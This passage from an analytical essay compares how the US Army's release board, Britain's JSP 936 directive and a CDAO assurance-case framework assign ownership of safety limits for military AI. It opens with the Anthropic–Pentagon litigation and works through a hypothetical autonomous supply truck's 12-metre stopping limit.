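The two decisions are partly compatible, since the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict on speech. Lin concluded that the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court concluded that it acted because the company refused a contract term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's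 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither side fully owned the limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic knew how Claude had performed in the company's own tests but could not see how the department used it, so it might never have learned of a breach. The department could see and control that use and had the money to test it, but its only duty to keep to the limit came from a contract it wanted to change. A usage policy of this kind is therefore weak protection, even if one agrees with its terms.

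Accepting "all lawful uses" would not settle whether a model is reliable enough for a particular weapon. The law may permit an attack that Claude would carry out badly. The department can reasonably want to make that judgement itself, but to do so it needs a stated error limit, a test and an official who accepts the remaining risk. Directive 3000.09 already requires testing for a weapon that includes such a model. But the department's operational test manual for AI leaves out generative models like Claude, so its testers must do this testing without a detailed method. Hazard analysis cannot settle the surveillance limit, because that limit concerns what a government should be allowed to know about its citizens.

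The dispute also created work for sustainment teams. In March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days. Contractors had built Claude into their own products to varying degrees, so each team first had to find out whether its system contained the model. If a similar order covered the supplier of the truck's detector, the Army would have 180 days to replace a component that needs 375 working days of trials on a single track. The Army could run trials on more tracks, park the trucks, run them slowly behind fences, or ask an official to accept the risk of using a detector that had not been fully tested.

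## Arrangements that make the three functions answer together

If the Army had to replace the supply vehicle's detector, engineers would choose the new model, testers would measure it and the sustainment team would install it. Each group could do its own part properly and still leave the vehicle needing 14.4 metres to stop, because no group is in charge of the total delay. The US Army tries to prevent such gaps by requiring a board to approve equipment before soldiers receive it. Britain's Ministry of Defence appoints a senior officer for AI in each of its organisations. Staff at the Pentagon's central AI office have proposed that a programme maintain a written argument and update it for as long as the system is in use.

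The most important difference for the depot mechanic is whether an arrangement makes someone act after the truck breaks its 12-metre limit. The arrangements also differ in whether they can stop a release, whether they still work after the contractor retrains the detector, and how much time they take.

### The Army's release board

The US Army must certify that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before issuing it to units, a process called materiel release. *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI* (Werner, 2023), a set of slides from the Army's Armaments Center, describes the process. The programme collects documents from the organisations that have examined the system, and a review board drawn from those organisations then decides whether the system's risk is acceptable.

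The three things the board certifies roughly match engineering, testing and sustainment:

| Certified as | What the board wants to know | Main documents for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Has someone identified each hazard, and then reduced or accepted it? | Safety certification and data, formal risk acceptance, safety confirmation from the Army's evaluators |
| Suitable | Does the truck meet its requirements and work reliably in realistic use? | The test command's evaluation, statements on reliability and software quality, an assessment of how people work with the truck |
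| Supportable | Can the Army repair the truck, update its software and train its users? | Logistics certification from the sustainment organisation, a software support statement, a training assessment, a fielding agreement, plan or notice for the receiving command |

The board's main strength is that it makes all three functions commit themselves in writing while the Army can still refuse the truck. A programme manager with no plans for retraining the detector would struggle to produce the software support statement, and would find that out before fielding rather than two winters later. The receiving command also learns what it will receive, so its staff can point out that people in their depots spend half the day crouching.

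But the board works from documents, and accurate documents can share a blind spot, such as a specification that mentions only standing adults.

The board also has less control after release. According to Werner, units may use a released system only for its intended form, fit and function, and any other use would be cause for a new evaluation. That rule would cover a truck that starts carrying wounded soldiers, but it is less clear whether it would cover one that still carries water but has moved to a busier depot. Werner does not say who must notice such a change or request the evaluation. The sustainment organisation has continuing duties under the support plan it approved, but supplying parts and software is a different duty from keeping the truck within 12 metres.

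Since Werner's slides, the Army has given the release decision to its new portfolio acquisition executives, as Edwards reported in 2026. These executives are also responsible for delivering equipment quickly. The board's value now depends on how easily an executive can release a truck despite an unfavourable report from the test command. The list of required documents may also have changed since the slides.

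### Release documents and the five principles

Werner's main proposal was to use these documents to show that a system meets the department's five ethical principles. He argued that the principles guide design and that the work required for release already puts that guidance into practice. The documents would therefore amount to an assurance case. The idea is attractive to a busy programme office because it needs no second set of paperwork.

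An assurance case is a broader version of a safety case. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) defines it as an auditable and compelling argument that a system will operate as intended, for a defined application in a defined environment. By this standard a stack of release documents is only the evidence. Someone still has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, and for some principles that is difficult:

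| Principle | What Werner relies on | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Test evaluation, reliability statement, safety and cybersecurity documents | Well before release, since these documents measure what the principle describes. None covers the rest of the system's life |
| Responsible | The release process as a whole | Partly. The risk acceptance identifies an official who took a decision, but not who answers for later use |
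| Traceable | Staffing and training reviews, the assessment of how people work with the system | Partly. These show whether users understand the truck, but not whether anyone can audit its training images |
| Equitable | Test evaluation and reliability statement, with bias treated as a kind of failure | By reinterpretation |
| Governable | Good design practice, with unintended behaviour treated as a reliability failure or a safety hazard | By reinterpretation, with no specific document |

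Treating bias as a failure can work, but only if testers look for it. The detector that missed two in five crouching people still found 99.1% of people overall, and a reliability statement could report only the overall figure. Werner expects the statement to cover the full range of operating conditions. It would show the gap in detection if someone counted posture, height or clothing as a condition, but none of the listed documents requires that.

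"Governable" fits worst. Werner mentions redundancy, guardrails and governors as ways to disengage a system, and these are reasonable design features. But none of the release documents is specifically meant to show that soldiers can stop a misbehaving truck, so a truck without a remote stop could still pass.

Werner acknowledged that data quality was a gap. The Armaments Center had selected two companies for six-month studies of how to assess training data and models. One approach relied on written records describing each dataset and model, and the other on direct measurements, such as the share of missing values and the balance between categories. The balance measure could still miss the supply vehicle's problem, because standing and crouching people are usually both labelled "person". The Center had also drawn up a roadmap of just over 100 pieces of work needed to reduce the risk of releasing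 AI systems, in areas that included requirements, contracts and the period after fielding. A list that long suggests the existing documents were some way from sufficient. Werner gave no example of an AI system released on the basis he proposed.

### Britain's directive on dependable AI

Britain relies more on standing duties than on a single decision. In its 2022 AI strategy, the Ministry of Defence said there is "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". That is sensible for a technology used in both personnel software and autonomous vehicles, but each limit on each system still needs an owner. The main rules for individual projects are in the ministry's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936.

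The directive applies to the ministry's staff from before a project has a firm concept until disposal. It separates what they "must" do from what they "should" do. If the British Army bought the supply vehicle, staff would have to:

- analyse the hazards that the AI introduces, and pass any new ones to the system's safety process as derived requirements
- define the conditions in which the AI may operate, and have measures in place that bound its behaviour, for example by place, time or function
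- test both old and new behaviour after an update
- monitor the AI's performance and its surroundings during use
- re-examine human control and lines of responsibility when the context of use changes.

The duty to turn hazards into requirements fills a gap in the American Responsible AI Toolkit, which lets a team finish with a list of concerns that never reaches the specification. The duties to monitor the surroundings and to reconsider a changed context would cover the move to a busier depot, whereas America's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be retested only when the system itself changes.

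Some of the most useful provisions are only recommendations. Requirements "should" explain how testers will check them, and contracts "should" consider long-term access to data, algorithms and models. A project team could therefore follow every compulsory rule and still be unable to inspect the training images after the contract ended. In *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Luke Pollard (2025) confirmed that AI bought from outside must meet the same standards as AI the ministry develops. A team that buys AI has much less access to the evidence that it meets those standards.

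JSP 936 also requires staff to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and to keep it out of use until someone reviews it at the appropriate level. For the supply vehicle, this is close to the duty an owner needs, but the directive does not specify which role must withdraw the system. The depot commander, the project team and the senior officer for AI could each assume that one of the others would do it. Elsewhere the directive requires the governance chain to identify who is responsible for each factor that affects the outcome, including the correctness of training data, so a project that followed it closely would have decided beforehand who must withdraw the system.

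Approval depends on an ethical risk rating. An organisation such as the Army can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and the most serious go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or occasionally to ministers. Staff rate the risk that remains when safeguards are in place and working as intended. The supply vehicle's main safeguard is its detector, which sometimes fails. A team that assumed the detector worked would rate the danger to mechanics as low, so the team should use its measured miss rate instead.

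Under the directive, JSP 936, existing British rules on risk and safety still govern who accepts a danger and what evidence a safety case needs, and staff apply them to AI risks too. This avoids two competing safety systems, and the ministry specifically warned its organisations against duplicate processes. It also means that JSP 936 can work only as well as the ordinary safety management around it.

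The Ministry of Defence said the directive was in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that cannot comply must assess and manage the extra risk. Even so, the directive's compulsory rules probably bind staff more firmly than the 2021 American memorandum, which called for Responsible AI in all applicable AI requirements but was not a department instruction.

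### What the senior officers can do

Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Britain uses "Responsible AI" to mean AI that follows the law and the ministry's ethical principles. By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated an officer, including the three armed services, the equipment-buying agency and the UK Hydrographic Office. Each organisation's executive board must also send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that others can audit.

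The officers matter most when a system changes hands. When the buying agency transfers a system to the Army, the agency's officer must make sure that the Army has proper lines of accountability. The Army's officer must then understand and accept the risk of using the system. American practice divides responsibility for the transfer between a release board and several officials who accept risk, whereas JSP 936 requires a specific person on each side to deal with the other. For the supply vehicle, the Army's officer could ask who will recalculate the stopping distance after an update, and refuse the transfer until there is an answer.

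The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public summary of the officers' first statements, describes a more modest role, "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". The officers are not responsible for technical delivery or for assuring or directly deploying individual systems, and they do not have full control within their organisations. Most risks stay at the local level, but the senior responsible owner, the official who answers for a particular project, passes the more serious ones upwards.

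That description is hard to reconcile with a duty to understand and accept the risk of each transferred system. An officer who covers the whole Army cannot know how one detector treats crouching people, so they would have to rely on the project's own account. They are therefore better placed to make sure each constraint has an owner than to own it themselves. Checking for owners is still useful, since nobody in the American arrangement clearly has that job.

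In October 2025 the Ministry of Defence judged that its implementation of Responsible AI was at a "formative stage". Every officer reported that the most significant problem was a shortage of qualified and experienced people. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Officers also wanted more consistent contract terms, and the work of turning general policy into guidance for particular uses was unfinished.

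Early examples suggested that working-level Responsible AI officers with a clear route to the senior officer were a good model. An officer in a transport unit, for example, could take a mechanic's report of a near miss and know where to send it. The ministry compared these officers to the staff who already run safety and accident programmes.

These findings come from officers describing their own organisations, and the ministry published only a summary, with no figures for systems that an officer had delayed, restricted or withdrawn. The ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but that would also be true of an organisation with very little of either.

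The ministry does not appear to have published a second report by early December 2026. The annual statements may exist internally, since the duty to write them continues. Other documents suggest the roles were not yet settled. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record officials saying that the detailed relationships under a wider reorganisation were still being worked out. The officials also said "governance clarity" might be one focus of a refreshed policy. Panel members suggested publishing case studies that show who, besides the senior officers, makes decisions. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026.

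*AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, reports that the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a more detailed practitioner's handbook in 2026. The handbook sets out the recommended activities, the evidence needed and the escalation routes between development teams, project owners and senior officers. It also has templates for recording the purpose, limits and risks of each model and system. Its section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

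Outside reviewers have reached similar conclusions about the remaining work. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a report in which Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence. They studied the directive's text rather than projects that had used it, and considered it a sound foundation that needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends redesigning contracts to suit how AI works, and notes that faster procurement alone does not solve this problem. Pressure for speed has still increased, and in the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the Defence Secretary and senior leaders urged staff to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries.

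### An argument that the programme keeps current

A release board can approve a truck in March and have no involvement when a new detector replaces the truck's original one in June. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the CDAO, tried to solve this in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* by making approval depend on continuing work.

The framework starts with a claim that the whole system, while operating within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The programme breaks this into smaller claims, gathers evidence for each and writes an argument connecting the evidence to the claims. It also writes a plan that covers monitoring, updates, incidents, roles, schedules and resources. Reviewers then decide whether to accept the argument. After fielding, the system counts as assured only while it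 stays within its scope, remains effective and poses no unacceptable risks. The programme must reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies a new risk.

For the supply vehicle's 12-metre constraint, part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Changes that reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The truck never exceeds 8 m/s | Analysis of the governor's code | An edit to the governor |
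| The detector finds people at 12 m, whatever their posture | Track trials and independent images | A retrained detector, a new camera, a different depot |
| The detector reports them within 0.3 s | Timing on a bench | A retrained detector, a new computer |
| The brakes take hold within 0.2 s and slow the truck at 4 m/s² | Braking trials with a full load | A heavier load, new tyres, a different surface |
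| Together these stop the truck within 12 m | The stopping formula | Any change to the speed, the delays or the braking rate |

The last column is most useful after fielding. A retrained detector reopens the claims about finding people, reporting them in time and stopping within 12 metres. The evidence about the governor and the brakes still stands, so testers don't need to revisit it. When they time the new detector at 0.6 seconds, the final claim fails, and the software team can no longer treat the extra delay as an internal matter. Extra water on board also reopens the final claim, but for a different reason.

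Kapusta and colleagues also wanted to bring together specialists who normally work apart. In one example, a cybersecurity team tests a robot for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Neither considers that an enemy could cause a dangerous manoeuvre by placing a misleading pattern in front of the robot's camera. A claim that the robot moves safely would need evidence from both groups.

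Monitoring is essential to this approach because even a good argument starts to become outdated as soon as it is accepted. *White paper* (2026), which concerns the transfer of civilian research to defence, warns that operating conditions can differ from those in field tests and undermine arguments based on testing alone. An inexpensive survey of how people stand and move in each new depot would provide evidence that a test track cannot.

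The framework does not prescribe roles, an acceptable level of risk or a method of assessment, so the programme has to name the people and find the resources in its own plan. A good plan could give the 12-metre constraint an owner with a duty, information and money, but a plan could also assign every task to "the programme" without naming anyone. Even under a good plan, the owner's authority would have to come from the department.

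Reviewers may also not know when to accept an argument. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops about autonomous machinery, found that a process can define how auditors assess a case without defining the conditions for accepting it. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same result. But suppose the truck completes 600 trials with crouching dummies and never breaks its limit. One reviewer might accept this, while another might object that it only shows a violation rate below 1 in 200. Setting an acceptance threshold in the specification would resolve this disagreement before the review.

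The workshop report proposes that the supplier, manufacturer and operator build one argument together, and considers letting a supplier withhold the details of its own part to protect trade secrets. The detector's supplier could then promise that the detector finds people at 12 metres without sharing the images behind that promise. The Army could test the promise on a track, but nobody outside the company could compare the images with a new depot.

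The framework is not binding on its own, since Kapusta and colleagues intended it to fit around existing processes rather than replace them. Other American guidance on AI has a similar weakness. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the department's rules for buying software to a scenario about a targeting programme. The core testing guidance did not fully cover AI, so the rules gave explicit direction on testing it only when combined with supplementary guidance from the CDAO.

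Kapusta and colleagues reported no trial of the framework. They concluded that practical use would need more detail on the steps and how they fit existing policy, and left templates, guides and examples for later work. The underlying method is the safety case, which Britain's offshore oil industry adopted after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. The Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, but it did not help because the people who signed it had not checked the evidence.

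### How the arrangements compare

| Question | Release board | JSP 936 and its senior officers | Continuing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act when the truck breaks its limit? | No new role; the programme office and support staff keep their existing duties | Ministry staff must withdraw the truck, but the directive does not specify which of them | Whoever the programme's plan names |
| Does it bind anyone after fielding? | Partly, through the support plan and the limits on use | Yes, although teams may tailor the rules | Only if an official or a contract makes the plan compulsory |
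| Can it stop a release? | Yes | Yes, through the approval levels and probably at handover | Not by itself |
| Does it survive a model update? | Only if someone sends the update back for review | Yes, on paper, since staff must test old and new behaviour | Yes, by design |
| When does it take most time? | Just before fielding | When a high risk rating sends the decision upwards | Early, when the programme writes the argument |

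There appear to be no published figures for how long any of these takes with an AI system, but invented numbers can show why the time matters. Suppose the truck fleet breaks its limit once every five days, or 0.2 times a day, and the contractor offers an update every 90 days. Nine updates in ten cut violations to half that starting rate, and one in ten raises them to double it.

If every update waits 60 days for a full review, each good one arrives too late to prevent 60 × 0.1 = 6 violations. If nine of ten updates are good, the delays allow 54 violations. The review also blocks the one bad update, which would have caused 90 × 0.2 = 18 extra violations before the next update replaced it. On these figures, the review does more harm than good if it takes more than 20 days. If half the updates were bad, a 60-day review would be worthwhile, because it would allow 30 violations and prevent 90.

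A programme office rarely knows in advance what share of its updates will be bad. It can avoid much of this problem by checking only what an update could have changed, which is the best reason to record which claims depend on which parts. Checking the slower detector's delay this way would take an afternoon.

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these arrangements reduces accidents or near misses with military AI. The evidence for the release board is a description and a proposal, the British officers have reported on their own progress, and the American framework exists only as a design. A useful first measure would be the number of days between a reported violation and a decision to restrict, repair or keep using the system. The US Army and the British ministry could both collect this even if nobody has been hurt.

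Until then, the strongest case is for combining them, because each supplies something the others lack. A release board could approve the argument and its upkeep plan together with the truck. The board would name the programme manager as the constraint's owner, and the receiving command would agree to report new loads and depots. A senior officer outside the programme could check at handover that the plan was funded. The approval would lapse for any truck whose detector, load or location the argument did not cover.

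This would create more work before fielding, and commanders would sometimes need permission to keep using trucks whose approval had lapsed. But the contractor's slower detector would need a new signature before anyone installed it, and a supply officer who added extra water would know that the 12-metre figure no longer applied.
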